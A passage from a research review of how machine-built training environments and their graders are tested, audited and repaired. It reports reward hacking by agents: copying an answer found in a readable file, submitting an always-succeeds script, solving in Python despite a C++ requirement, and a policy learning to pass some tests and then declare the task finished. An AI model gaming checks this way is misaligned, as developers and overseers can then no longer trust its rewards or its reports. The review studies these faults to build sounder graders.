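Repair gives a faulty environment several chances to pass, which raises the same problem as pass@16. If the validator missed a fault 10% of the time, and the revisions never fixed it, the environment would have a 27% chance of passing within three rounds. So the best evidence for *POSEIDON* is the sample that people checked afterwards. Three PhD researchers independently reviewed 600 environments, and all three approved 95.5% of them. If the sample is representative, about 4,400 environments in the collection would fail the same review.

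### Solutions from an agent that has not seen the answer

*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) separates the builder from the solver more fully. It turns research papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve a working but mediocre program. An author agent writes the task, the starting program and the evaluator. A reproducer agent then implements the paper's method from scratch, using the paper and the materials a solver would get. It does not see the author agent's implementation of the method, the construction history, the test data or the target score. The environment passes this stage only if the reproduced method scores better than the starting program on the hidden test data.

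In one environment, the task is to estimate the state of a simulated weather system from noisy observations of half its variables. The average error is 1.786 for the starting program and 1.390 for the reproduced method. This result is evidence that the instructions contain enough information to work from, that the task leaves room for improvement, and that the evaluator rewards a method its author did not write. An evaluator that accepted only the author agent's output format would probably fail this test.

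The reproduction stage eliminated nine of the 198 environments that reached it, and 180 of the 213 attempted environments passed every stage. Environments that passed after repairs count as passing, and 79% of the accepted ones needed at least one repair. The process used a median of 170 million tokens per accepted environment, though nearly all the input tokens were cheap re-reads of stored text.

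However, the author, reproducer and reviewer agents in the main run were all Claude Opus 5, in separate sessions. This prevents one agent from copying another's answer, but two copies of the same model could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The risk is somewhat lower because both copies have to match a method that people described in the paper, but using a different model as the reproducer would make the test stronger. The developers later built 30 environments with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it replaced Claude in every role.

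Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the task and its solution as equally open to doubt. Their pipeline, GRADUS, writes tasks for existing customer-service software, such as an airline's booking system, where whether the agent should cancel a booking may depend on the cabin class, the time since purchase and the customer's insurance. A model writes a task and a provisional reference solution, and code runs the solution to check that it at least executes. A second agent, which cannot see the reference solution, then tries to help a simulated customer with the task.

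Code replays the reference actions and the agent's actions from the same starting state. If the outcomes agree and the coded policy checks pass, the pipeline accepts the task, the reference and the agent's solution together. If the outcomes disagree, a model examines the difference and decides which side to revise. For example, the agent may have broken a rule, or the task may mention a booking that doesn't exist.

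This arrangement can use disagreements that a pass@16 filter would discard to correct the reference. In the invoice example, an agent that counted from delivery would produce a different total, and the comparison could reveal the builder's mistake. Ping and colleagues also argue that discarding every failure biases a collection towards easy tasks, because tasks that combine many rules are more likely to contain errors, as are their solutions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GRADUS tasks and, separately, on the same amount of data from each of three pipelines that discard failures. It averaged 76% on two customer-service benchmarks with GRADUS and 59% with the best alternative. GRADUS also chooses its tasks to cover more of the software's rules, so repair may account for only part of the difference.

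The two solutions are not fully independent, because an evaluator compares the agent's work with the reference between attempts and gives the agent feedback. If the reference is wrong, this feedback could lead the agent to the same error, so that the two solutions agree. Ping and colleagues say that an agreed solution cannot pass if it is inconsistent with the environment, because code, not a model, makes the final decision. This is true for any rule that the software or the coded checks enforce, but a solution that misreads what the customer wants could still pass if it breaks none of those rules.

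### Submissions that should earn nothing

A rejection test is easy to run because it needs no solution. Gandhi and colleagues run each task's final tests on the untouched container and require them to fail. This rules out tasks that are already complete at the start and tests that would pass whatever the agent did. It doesn't rule out a test that accepts any output file at the right path, because that test also fails when the file is missing.

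The result can be harder to interpret when a grader gives partial credit. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 banking tasks with graders that combine code and a judge. Rupawalla worked out what an agent that did nothing would earn. In 45 tasks, a failed mandatory check sets the reward to 0. In the other five, the coded checks cap the reward at between 0.67 and 0.90, depending on the task. An idle agent would reach those caps only if the judge passed every criterion left to it, and Rupawalla did not run the judge on these cases.

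Such a gap would matter more in training than in a benchmark. In *Bank-World*, an attempt that breaks a mandatory rule earns 0. If doing nothing earned even 0.3, a GRPO update would favour doing nothing over any attempt that broke such a rule. A guarantee that the empty submission gets less than full reward is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that it gets no reward, and a developer who uses partial credit needs the stronger one.

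*CoworkEnv* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes office tasks, such as finding the customer tickets that have been open for more than 48 hours and emailing the account manager. Before adding a task to the collection, the pipeline tests the task's grader on three artificial records of an agent's actions. A record that meets all the conditions must get full marks for completion and safety. An empty record must get zero for completion. A record with a forbidden action added, such as approving a suspicious payment request, must get zero for safety.

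The forbidden-action record is useful because an agent in training may well produce something like it, completing all the work but committing one serious violation. But all three records come from the task's own list of conditions, so they can show that the grading code applies the list but not that the list matches the request. If the builder wrote 24 hours where the request says 48, a record that satisfies the 24-hour condition would earn full marks. An artificial record also doesn't show that an agent could carry out those actions in the workspace, though Xie and colleagues later run a teacher model on the tasks and set aside those it rarely completes.

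For some of the tasks, two models split the writing. One writes the request and the records. The other, in a separate context, gets the records and a note about the safety scenario, and decides what the grader should check. This makes a misreading in the request less likely to carry over to the grader, though the note could still pass it on.

An agent can also earn a reward by guessing, without reading anything. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026), a set of 321 tasks based on Indian payments, tax, travel and customer service, measures this with three scripted agents. One submits nothing, one refuses every request, and one always gives the most common answer. None should solve more than 25% of the tasks in an environment. On the 50 payment tasks, they solve zero, zero and two respectively. An empty-folder test would not detect a collection in which "refuse" is the right answer half the time.

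### Correct work in an unexpected form

The total 12480.00 fails the invoice script because the builder wrote the script's tests with one particular file in mind. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests in its own pipeline can easily overfit to the reference solution and reject other valid ones, because a model writes the tests after that solution. An acceptance test cannot reveal this problem because it runs only the reference solution, which the tests already fit.

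An assertion is a single condition within a test. One remedy for assertions that are too loose or too strict is to have the agent write each one in four phases. The agent first drafts the assertion. It then imagines a lazy student who submits an empty file, incorrect data or a hard-coded dummy answer, and tightens the assertion if any of these would pass. Next, it imagines an expert who solves the task in a different way, and loosens the assertion if that solution would fail. Finally, it writes the final version.

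For the invoice script, the attack phase should prompt the builder to check the rows, and the refinement phase should prompt it to compare totals as numbers, so the procedure targets both faults in the table. But the procedure is only an instruction in a prompt. The agent simulates the lazy student and the expert in its own reasoning, and a model that didn't think of 12480.00 while drafting may not think of it while refining. The check at the end of each stage confirms only that the expected files exist. Peng and colleagues are right that a runnable solution script certifies that the task is achievable, but checking that the file exists doesn't show that the script runs.

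In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested graders on real alternative results instead of imagined ones. The benchmark has 48 business operations and software engineering tasks intended for teams of agents. The reference solution passes on all 48, and the untouched workspace passes on none. For 12 of the tasks, they also prepared a second legitimate result different from the reference, and the graders accepted all 12.

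Even if the 12 cases were a random sample, by the same calculation as before, 12 acceptances would be compatible with graders that reject up to 22% of valid alternatives. The sample was not random, because Chen and colleagues chose two tasks from each category and devised the alternatives themselves. An alternative that a designer thought of is probably easier for a grader to accommodate than one that a policy discovers after a thousand attempts.

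Rupawalla's tests on one loan task show how specific the alternatives have to be. The coded checks accept an approval that identifies the loan, an approval with the account field left blank, and separate emails to customers instead of a joint one. In another task, a model decided to pay a customer $204 as two credits of $121 and $83 because it guessed that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". A single credit was also economically valid, so a grader that accepted only one of these methods would have been wrong.

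*Navital Gym* shows what can happen without such tests. Each of its environments has a scripted reference agent that should get a perfect score, but the instructions for the payment tasks didn't say the answer had to be a flat list of fields. Some models grouped the fields under a heading, and the grader marked them missing even when every value was right. The scripted agent presumably used the layout the grader expected. When Bathla changed the grader to accept one level of grouping, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 32 of 50 tasks instead of 26.

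Earlier corrections had a larger effect. Between two versions, Bathla fixed errors in the tasks and graders and scored the models again. Out of 321 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 went from solving 264 to 315, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 256 to 302, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 177 to 205. About 50 of Opus's 57 apparent failures disappeared, but false negatives don't explain all of the increase, because some of the changes were to instructions and others made the grading stricter.

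### Near misses

A near miss is a submission that does most of the task but gets something important wrong. It is the closest thing to what a partly trained policy produces. Two of the four models that Rupawalla tested on *Bank-World* produced a near miss that closely resembles the invoice example. The task was to distribute $40,000 among three business partners. All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, but in 15 of them, eight by Gemini 4 Argon and seven by Grok 4.7, one partner received $165 too much and the other two received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. A grader that checked only the total would have passed all 15, but Rupawalla's grader also checks the allocation, so it failed them.

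Rupawalla looked for such gaps systematically by *mutation*, which means changing one thing in a set of actions. The 141 mutations of the multi-turn tasks include payments off by one cent, duplicate payments, late approvals and missing emails. In 120 cases, a coded check that had not failed before now failed. The banking software refused eight duplicate payments, and in seven cases other evidence in the records still met the requirement. The remaining six left out actions that only the judge assesses, so no coded check detected the omission.

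These results are good evidence that the coded checks respond to small errors. They don't show how much the errors would lower the reward, because Rupawalla did not compute the full reward for the altered attempts. In the multi-turn tasks, a failed check that isn't mandatory may only reduce the score.

*MAC-Bench* shows that a result can fail a check without losing any reward. For each of the same 12 tasks, Chen and colleagues prepared one result with missing work, one in which two parts of the work contradict each other, and one that damages something the agent should have left alone. The graders rejected all 36. But *MAC-Bench* also reports a progress score, the share of the task's goals that the agent achieved. In seven of the 12 tasks, the result that damaged protected material still had a progress score of 100%. One of these results completed a change to a software library but altered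 how the library reports errors. A developer who used the progress score as the reward, because it gives more information than a pass or fail, would give all seven results full reward.

A grader that checks only the final state can also miss a skipped step. For example, an agent that fails to verify a customer's identity can leave the database in the same state as one that verifies it. Bathla cites TauIndianBankBench, a set of 1,000 retail-banking tasks. In its reported results, between 6.5% and 12.0% of each tested model's sessions looked successful from the final records alone, even though the assistant had skipped a required step or made a change that nobody requested.

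Sometimes a near miss gets full reward because the task is too easy, not because the grader is faulty. *Navital Gym* includes a scripted agent for tax questions that reads all the documents but makes two careless slips. It still scores 80% on the public tasks. If the slips don't affect the answer to a question, the grader is right to accept that answer. But a policy could earn most of the reward on this set without learning to avoid either slip.

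Builder agents seem to find this kind of checking especially difficult. *RSI-Forge* used a model to classify the passages in its records that describe repairs. Of these passages, 66% concerned checks that could not detect the failure they were meant to detect, 54% concerned checks that inspected a different copy of the code from the one that mattered, and 37% concerned ways to raise the score without doing the intended work. The categories overlap, and the paper reports no human confirmation of the classification. The pipeline found these faults and tried to repair them, so they show what builders get wrong at first. Audits of finished environments better indicate how many defects remain.

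### Leaked answers

The tests so far all assume that the policy has to solve the task to get the answer. If the invoice instruction said "the total should come to 12480", or the builder left notes containing the answer in the folder, even a perfect grading script would reward the policy for copying.

Xie and colleagues search each request for the identifiers that make up the answer, such as the numbers of the tickets the agent must find, and reject the task if any appear. Bathla's leak test checks every task in every environment to make sure that hidden fields, such as the expected answer, do not reach the agent. Both tests are exact and take little compute, and each rules out the kind of accidental leak it checks for. The search would miss a description that identifies the right ticket without giving its number, and the leak test would miss an answer in a place it does not cover.

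A leak test establishes that particular routes to the grading materials are closed, but a policy that can run its own code can look for others. The *RSI-Forge* evaluator loads the hidden test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before it runs the submitted program, and the policy never sees its score on that data while it works. The developers still report that some environments left other grading materials accessible. Human experts who reviewed 90 of the environments also rated resistance to shortcuts lower than the model judges did.

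### Which systems run which tests

The systems differ in where they get a solution that should pass and which bad submissions they try. The last three in this table are benchmarks or sets of public test tasks, and the rest are pipelines that produce environments for training or for agents to improve on.

| System | What must pass | Source of the correct solution | What must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
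| *Endless Terminals* | One of 16 attempts | o3, without the builder's notes | The untouched workspace |
| *Envs-FORGE* | The reference solution | The model that wrote the tests | Not part of the acceptance rule |
| *LiteCoder-Terminal* | Other valid solutions, as the builder imagines them | The same pipeline, before it writes the tests | Empty, wrong and hard-coded files, as the builder imagines them |
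| *CoworkEnv* | An artificial complete record | The task's own list of conditions | An empty record, and one with a forbidden action |
| *POSEIDON* | A review by GPT-5.5 | A program based on published scientific code | Left to the reviewer's judgement |
| *RSI-Forge* | The paper's method, which must beat the starting program | A separate agent that has not seen the author's version | Submissions that break the interface or the task's rules |
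| GRADUS | A reference and an agent's solution with the same outcome | Two agents, with feedback based on the reference | Solutions that break coded policy checks |
| *Bank-World* | References on 50 tasks, and some alternatives | Supplied with the benchmark | No action on 50 tasks, and 141 mutations |
| *MAC-Bench* | References on 48 tasks, and alternatives on 12 | Supplied with the benchmark | Untouched workspaces on 48 tasks, and 36 faulty results on 12 |
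| *Navital Gym* | A scripted reference agent | Supplied with the benchmark | Scripted agents that read nothing, beyond 25% of tasks |

Testing with real alternatives and deliberate near misses would have exposed both faults in the invoice script. These tests appear mainly in the benchmarks, which have between 48 and 321 tasks, and even there Chen and colleagues ran the full set of tests on only 12 tasks. Someone has to think of each alternative and confirm that it is correct, which is slow for a person and circular if the builder agent does it.

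Near misses should be easier to produce in bulk, because a pipeline that has a reference solution can damage it automatically. For example, it could delete one row from overdue.csv, replace an overdue invoice with one that isn't due, or change the total by a cent, and run the script after each change. This doesn't require another model to understand the task, and deleting a row would have revealed that the invoice script never checks the rows. These tests would not reveal that the builder had misread the payment policy, because every damaged file would be based on the same wrong answer.

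## Audits of finished environments and training without the defective ones

Once a collection of environments is public, outsiders can read its graders, try to exploit them, and train models with and without the environments that look faulty. This catches problems that the original validity tests missed. However, these outsiders usually rely on language models too, and many are promoting their own methods.

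In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 inspect TMax, the collection of command-line tasks that Ivison and colleagues generated. GPT-5.4 judged 64.2% of the environments defective. Yao and colleagues then trained models on some of the remaining environments and got better results than with the full collection. The inspection reveals a lot about how generated graders fail, but the training result is harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues changed more than the quality of the graders.

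### A model reads 14,399 environments

For each environment, GPT-5.4 read the instruction, the test script and the files that define the container, but didn't run anything. It judged whether a competent agent that followed the instruction would understand the task and pass, and whether the tests checked the work itself. It then labeled the environment "clean" or gave it one of the seven defects below. The last column follows from the definitions.

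| Defect | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | The tests check only the format, a few fixed cases or a value the agent reports about itself | False positives |
| Answer leak | The instruction or a file in the workspace contains the answer | False positives |
| Instruction and verifier disagree | The tests demand something the instruction doesn't ask for | False negatives |
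| Ambiguous instruction | Two readings are reasonable, but the tests accept only one | False negatives |
| Instruction and workspace disagree | A file, program or service that the task needs is missing | Nobody can complete the task as written |
| Trivial task | The agent only has to write a constant or copy a file | Correct rewards that teach little |
| Other | For example, the tests crash or the task needs a network connection | Varies |

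GPT-5.4 classified 35.8% of the environments as clean and 40.4% as having weak verifiers, more than all the other defects combined. Yao and colleagues repeated the audit on two other collections, where only 10.1% of TermiGen and 3.3% of TerminalTraj were rated clean. Weak verifiers were again the most common defect.

These shares depend on how strict the reader is. One TMax task asks for a C program that processes old log files and then watches a folder for new ones. The tests check that a process with the right name is running and that its counts are correct before and after a new file arrives. They would also pass a Python program with that name, even though the instruction asks for C. GPT-5.4 labeled this a weak verifier, but someone who only wanted correct counts might accept the tests.

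Yao and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by having Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample of 120 environments, 15 for each of the eight verdicts, without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. Claude agreed that 94 of the 105 environments labeled defective had a defect, but agreed that only 6 of the 15 labeled clean were clean. The two models chose the same verdict for only 22.5% of the environments, partly because one environment can have several defects.

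If these rates held for the whole collection, Claude would label only about a fifth of TMax clean. The estimate is rough because it relies on 15 environments labeled clean. Agreement between two models also doesn't replace human confirmation, and both models may tend to find fault when asked to look for it. In Agent World Model, too, the models inspecting the environments found bugs far more often than they found tasks that a bug would block.

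### Wrong rewards in both directions

Yao and colleagues also describe ten rollouts that received the wrong reward, five too high and five too low. These are stronger evidence than the verdicts because an agent actually encountered the fault.

In one false positive, the task was to recover the text of a news ticker from a video. Early on, the agent found the correct text in a file it could read. It still tried to extract the text from the video, but its version had a similarity of 0.368 to the correct text, below the 0.85 the grader required. The agent then replaced its answer with the text from the file and received the full reward.

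Another task asked the agent to write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported success for every comparison, even when checking whether version 0.9.0 is at least 1.0.0. The agent noticed this and wrote a script that always reports success. The grader compared the script with the broken original, found no difference and gave a reward of 1. The agent did copy the program's behaviour, but the instruction also asked for working comparisons and Boolean operators, so the designer clearly intended more than that.

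In a third case, the instruction required the solution to be entirely in C++. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent worked out the answer in Python and saved it. The grader checked that an executable C++ program existed and that the answer was correct, but never ran the program.

The earlier validity tests could have caught the first two faults. A leak test that searched the workspace for the expected text would have found the file. A rejection test of the version task, using a script that always reports success, would have shown that the grader accepts the script.

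One of the false negatives comes from an arithmetic mistake. The formula in the instruction gives 0.664799, but the grader expects 0.664815 and rejects the correct value. In another task, the agent has to find the strongest frequency in a signal derived from a DNA sequence. The peak is at position 50,000, with a magnitude of about 1,311, but the grader expects position 10,000, where the magnitude is about 322. Whoever wrote the grader assumed that the fundamental frequency would be the strongest.

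A third example is a grader that relies on a faulty reference program. The task is to find the latest video frame at or before a given time by binary search, which only works on a sorted list, but the reference program searches an unsorted one. For one query, the agent sorted the list and correctly returned 120, but the reference program returned 97, so the agent got no reward.

The last two cases resemble the invoice grader whose builder misread the payment policy. A reference solution with the same mistake would pass an acceptance test.

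Some false negatives can also teach a specific bad habit. One task asks the agent to keep only the letters a to z and spaces in a text. The agent used the Rust function `is_ascii_alphabetic`, and its output was correct. But the grader also searched the source code for `is_alphabetic`, a different function that accepts letters such as é too, and gave a reward of 0 when it didn't find that name. If other rollouts in the same group used `is_alphabetic` and passed, a GRPO update would favour the function that fits the instruction less well.

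### What the TMax training comparison separates

About 5,150 environments passed the reading stage. Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 attempt each one twice and discarded the roughly one-third that it failed both times. This left about 3,500 environments, a quarter of the original collection.

Two failures are even weaker evidence of a faulty task than the 16 failures in the *Endless Terminals* filter, so this step removes many hard tasks along with the impossible ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it removes tasks that are too difficult as well as tasks incompatible with their software.

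The full recipe, RIVER, also penalises repetition. If a turn's command and output both closely resemble those of an earlier turn, the training software subtracts 0.05 from the advantage of every token in the later turn. RIVER therefore differs from ordinary training on TMax in the apparent quality of the graders, the difficulty of the tasks and the reward for the agent's behaviour.

The most direct comparison starts with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues had already trained on 78,000 demonstrations. The scores are averages over four command-line benchmarks.

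| Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| About 3,500 random TMax environments | 17.7 |
| RIVER, with about 3,500 filtered environments | 19.4 |

Training on the random environments gave three quarters of RIVER's improvement, 5.2 points out of 6.9, although GPT-5.4 would probably classify nearly two thirds of them as defective. The remaining 1.7-point gap is about twice its standard error, with three seeds for each score, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. On one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Pro, training on the random set gave a slightly higher score, 23.7 against 23.0.

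The paper's main table makes the advantage look larger because it compares RIVER's 19.4 with the 14.6 scored by an 8-billion-parameter model that Ivison and colleagues trained on the full TMax collection. That model used different software to interact with the command line and had not been trained on the 78,000 demonstrations. Yao and colleagues' own starting model scored 17.7 after training on the random set, so most of the 4.8-point difference does not come from filtering.

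The repetition penalty probably also explains some of the 1.7 points. Yao and colleagues trained on the filtered set with and without the penalty, and the average was noticeably higher with it. They don't say whether the random run also used it. If it didn't, the two filters together contributed less than 1.7 points.

Task difficulty could account for much of the rest. A random set should contain more tasks on which every rollout fails than a set filtered to tasks GPT-5.4 can solve, so the same 400 training steps would produce fewer useful updates. Training on the filtered set could therefore produce a better model even if its graders were no more accurate. A run that applied only the two-attempt filter and kept the weak verifiers would show how much the reading stage contributes.

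A second comparison uses four models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues followed most of Ivison and colleagues' recipe but trained only on the filtered environments. Models of every size did better with the filtered set than with the full collection. On average, their improvement over the starting model was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 30% larger improvement would be, for example, a gain of 13 points instead of 10.

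The filtered set is unlikely to have done better at all four sizes by chance alone. These runs also used the same starting models as Ivison and colleagues, which removes one problem with the 8-billion-parameter comparison. However, Yao and colleagues took the scores for the full collection from the earlier paper instead of repeating the training, and they ran their containers on different infrastructure. They again applied both filters together, so these runs can't separate the effects of grader quality and task difficulty.

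Another experiment suggests that losing many sound environments does little harm, so a strict reader that often raises false alarms may be good enough for choosing training data. Yao and colleagues divided the filtered set into eight subject areas and trained on fewer and fewer of them. On about 300 held-out tasks, the model solved 32.3% before reinforcement learning, 53.9% after training on all eight areas, 53.6% after training on four, and 49.2% after training on two, which contained about 800 environments. The held-out tasks come from the same collection, though, so their graders probably behave much like those used in training.

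Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for inspecting their work before finishing. Inspection had predicted success about as well as avoiding repetition had. Rewarding it made it more common but didn't improve the benchmark scores. An agent can easily learn to print a file before finishing without learning to notice what is wrong with it.

### Websites where nobody can finish the task

Most of the defects in TMax concern what the grader accepts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied a more basic problem, that many tasks on generated websites can't be completed. They had a language model generate 500 sites for areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare, with 6,842 tasks. A program then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of them.

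In one example, the agent has to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The product list shows a price of $24.99, but the product page shows $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changes the page without adding anything to the cart, and the route to the cart is missing. The grader requires the order's status to become "placed", but no button on the site can change that status. Each page looks plausible on its own, and screenshots would reveal only the inconsistent price.

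Zhang and colleagues use code to check links, data types and the connections between pages and the database. Four GPT-4 agents then look for missing page elements, implausible content, contradictions between pages and tasks that can't be completed. The pipeline repairs the faults in order of importance, starting with those that cause others, and rechecks the affected parts. After three rounds of repair, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, rising to 94.8% by the end. The process took an average of 18 minutes per site.

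The same search program helped guide the repairs, so it might have missed the faults that remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of a sample of tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks themselves and completed 91.7%. The improvement is real, although the people who replayed the tasks had also designed the method.

Simple checks by code alone helped much less, because repairing a broken link is not enough if the page it leads to doesn't do anything. The checks raised the share of feasible tasks to 53.2%, but people's success rate on the tasks fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

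Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy with fewer than 10 million parameters to choose among the links, buttons and fields on a page. It earned a reward of 1 for completing the task, plus 0.5 times any change in a progress score between 0 and 1. It lost 0.2 when the site rejected a change to the database, and 0.01 for every step. Because of the partial credit and penalties, even an impossible task can change the policy's weights, as in Agent World Model.

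Training on the unrepaired sites gave weak results, and adding rewards for partial progress helped only a little. Repairing the sites improved learning even when the policy received a reward only for finishing, and combining repaired sites with progress rewards gave the best results.

Experiments that removed one part of the method at a time show that the design of the reward mattered almost as much as repair. The full method reached a success rate of 58.7% on held-out sites. Without the check for feasible tasks, the success rate was 38.5%, and 75.6% of the tasks were feasible. Without the progress rewards, it was 42.6%, even though the sites were just as sound. Without validation of database changes, it was 48.1%, although 93.9% of the tasks were still feasible.

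Zhang and colleagues also tested the policies on three existing benchmarks that their pipeline had not generated.

| Benchmark | Unrepaired sites | Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | Repaired sites, with progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena subset | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

If the run on unrepaired sites also rewarded only finishing, repair alone accounts for more than half of the improvement on WebShop and MiniWoB++, and for 2.3 points on the WebArena tasks, which is within the margin of error. Results on these benchmarks are better evidence than success on the generated sites, because a policy can't do well on the benchmarks just by learning the generator's quirks.

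In the clearest test of cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues put one kind of defect back into repaired sites and trained the same policy again. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible completion conditions caused the largest drops in success. Wrong or implausible content was the most common kind of defect in the original sites, but often had only a modest effect. Faults in how the site updates its database were also harmful because they made the progress rewards unreliable.

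The share of environments with "at least one defect" is a poor measure of harm to training, because a misspelled product description and a missing checkout button both count as defects, but only the missing button stops the agent from buying anything.

### A booking site before and after repair

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research continue inspecting their environments during training. They built ten detailed copies of common kinds of software, such as email, banking and a lodging marketplace, and two collections of pages for practising specific controls. Whenever a model fails a task, agents check whether the model, the application, the task or the grader is at fault. If the cause is unclear, they prefer to repair the environment. A repair must not make a task easier just to raise the success rate.

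One fault was in the control for choosing the number of guests on the booking site, EchoStay. People could set it easily, but agents couldn't operate it reliably, so their bookings kept the default number and failed. With the control repaired, the share of these bookings that could be completed rose from 48% to 78%. On a forum site, after faster page loading and other repairs, agents solved 36 of 37 tasks that had all failed before. In a chat application, the grader no longer matched the data, and correcting it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

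These cases show that a single fault can affect many tasks. A training run that counted each failure as the model's mistake would include dozens of misleading examples from the forum alone.

Pandya and colleagues trained one model on data from the original EchoStay, and it solved 16.2% of EchoStay's tasks. A second model, trained on data from the repaired version, solved 38.5%. Both models were trained by supervised learning on GPT-5.4's successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning. A broken control therefore mattered mainly because it removed useful demonstrations, not because it assigned rewards to the model's own failures.

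The two scores also come from different tests. Pandya and colleagues tested each model on its own version of the site, and the repaired version allowed tasks that had been impossible before. Giving both models the same test on the repaired site would show how much the model had improved and how much the test had changed. The researchers argue that testing the effect of the environment separately makes no sense, because the set of possible tasks depends on the environment. However, that only prevents the new tasks from running on the old site.

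The paper's main results suggest that the change in the test affected the scores. Before training on the Echoverse tasks, the starting model solved 20.5% of the EchoStay tasks, more than the 16.2% that the first trained model solved on the original site. These EchoStay tasks appear to be from the repaired site, since Pandya and colleagues give the same GPT-5.4 score of 50.4% in the main results and for the repaired site. On the repaired site, training therefore added about 18 points, less than the 22.3-point difference between the two versions. Better data from the repaired site may have caused much of that improvement, but the comparison can't show how much.

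In another *Echoverse* experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained models on simple and detailed imitations of two websites, then tested them on the real sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the score was 80% before training, 75% after training on the simple version and 85% after training on the detailed one. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it stayed at 48% with the simple version and rose to 65% with the detailed one. The drop on Allrecipes represents only a few tasks, so it is weak evidence that simple environments do harm. The gain on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that detailed ones help, although the tasks in the detailed version were also longer and more varied.

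### Attacking the tests and repairing them

An auditor who suspects a fault after reading a grader can prove it by finding a wrong submission that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an audit of two collections of software-repair tasks, in which an agent changes a program to fix a bug and tests decide whether the fix works. In the audit, an attacker looked for a change that was known to be incorrect but would still pass the tests.

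The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. People had screened this benchmark's tasks before its release. On R2E-Gym, a collection for training agents, the attacker succeeded on at least 25.0% of the tasks. These figures are minimum estimates of the share of tasks whose tests can pass a wrong fix, because a more persistent attacker might find others.

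These figures aren't directly comparable with the 40.4% of TMax environments that GPT-5.4 judged to have weak verifiers. Reported faults can far outnumber proven ones. In an audit of five benchmarks for formal mathematical proofs, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, 398 of the 4,833 reported findings had a mechanical proof. Many of the others may be real, but someone would have to check them.

Adding a test that rejects a wrong fix can harden a grader, but the new test may also reject correct fixes, replacing a false positive with a false negative. In the software-repair audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the reference fix.

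Running the reference fix against every new test catches this mistake. At the reported defect rate, a developer would have to generate about 2.6 tests for each one that passes this check. That may be practical, but a test that passes can still reject other correct fixes. For example, the Rust grader that searched for a function name would pass if the reference solution used that function.

Repeated hardening makes this risk worse. Each successful attack leads to another restriction, and only the reference solution limits how strict the tests can become. To counter this, the developer needs to run a set of different correct solutions after every change. A hardening report that counts only blocked attacks will look better as the tests become stricter, even if they start rejecting correct solutions.

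More tests can also help when there is no deliberate attacker. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, reduced measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. They also report wrong reference solutions in 11% of HumanEval problems. People wrote that benchmark, so human-written material can have faulty tests and reference answers too.

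### Which faults a policy will find

An audit tests a grader on a fixed set of submissions, but a policy's submissions change as it learns. A fault affects training only if the policy triggers it, and the share of faulty environments doesn't show how often that will happen.

In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, Yao and colleagues trained for 400 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 8 rollouts of each task, for a total of 102,400 rollouts. With about 3,500 environments, each task averaged about 29 rollouts. If a trick works on only one task and the policy tries it once in every 1,000 rollouts, there is about a 3% chance that it will appear at all during training. But if the policy looks for files with names like "ground truth" at the same rate on every task, it will do so about 100 times. If many environments contain such a file, this habit can earn rewards repeatedly and become more common.

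An audit should look for faults that the same trick can exploit in many environments. A model that judges each environment separately can easily miss them. They are especially likely when a single agent built the whole collection, because it may leave the answer in the same place or omit the same check in thousands of environments.

The outcome of training on the same environments can depend on the policy. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues trained policies on TermiGen with a reward for passing some of the tests and a bonus for passing all of them. One policy started from a narrow set of about 13,600 demonstrations. During training, its reward and its score on held-out TermiGen tasks rose, but its performance on outside benchmarks fell. Its rollouts became shorter, and it learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

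Another policy started from the broader set of 78,000 demonstrations. Its performance on the outside benchmarks improved after training with the same environments and reward. Yao and colleagues suggest that it already had the skills to do the tasks and so had less need for shortcuts. The larger number of demonstrations may also have helped.

Gupta and Joshi argue that audits of fixed outputs may underestimate how often a policy will find errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. The two TermiGen runs show why it would need to be measured during training. Both used the same environments, so GPT-5.4's estimate that 10.1% of them were clean can't explain any difference between the runs.

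## Reference-free graders: how they work and how often they are wrong

Most of the graders described so far compare a rollout with a reference, such as a stored total, an expected database or a reference program. A letter asking a customer to pay an overdue invoice has no suitable reference, because two good letters may not share a single sentence. Other tasks have too many acceptable end states to list. Even when a check is possible, someone has to write it. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, relies on more than a hundred checking programs that people wrote by hand.

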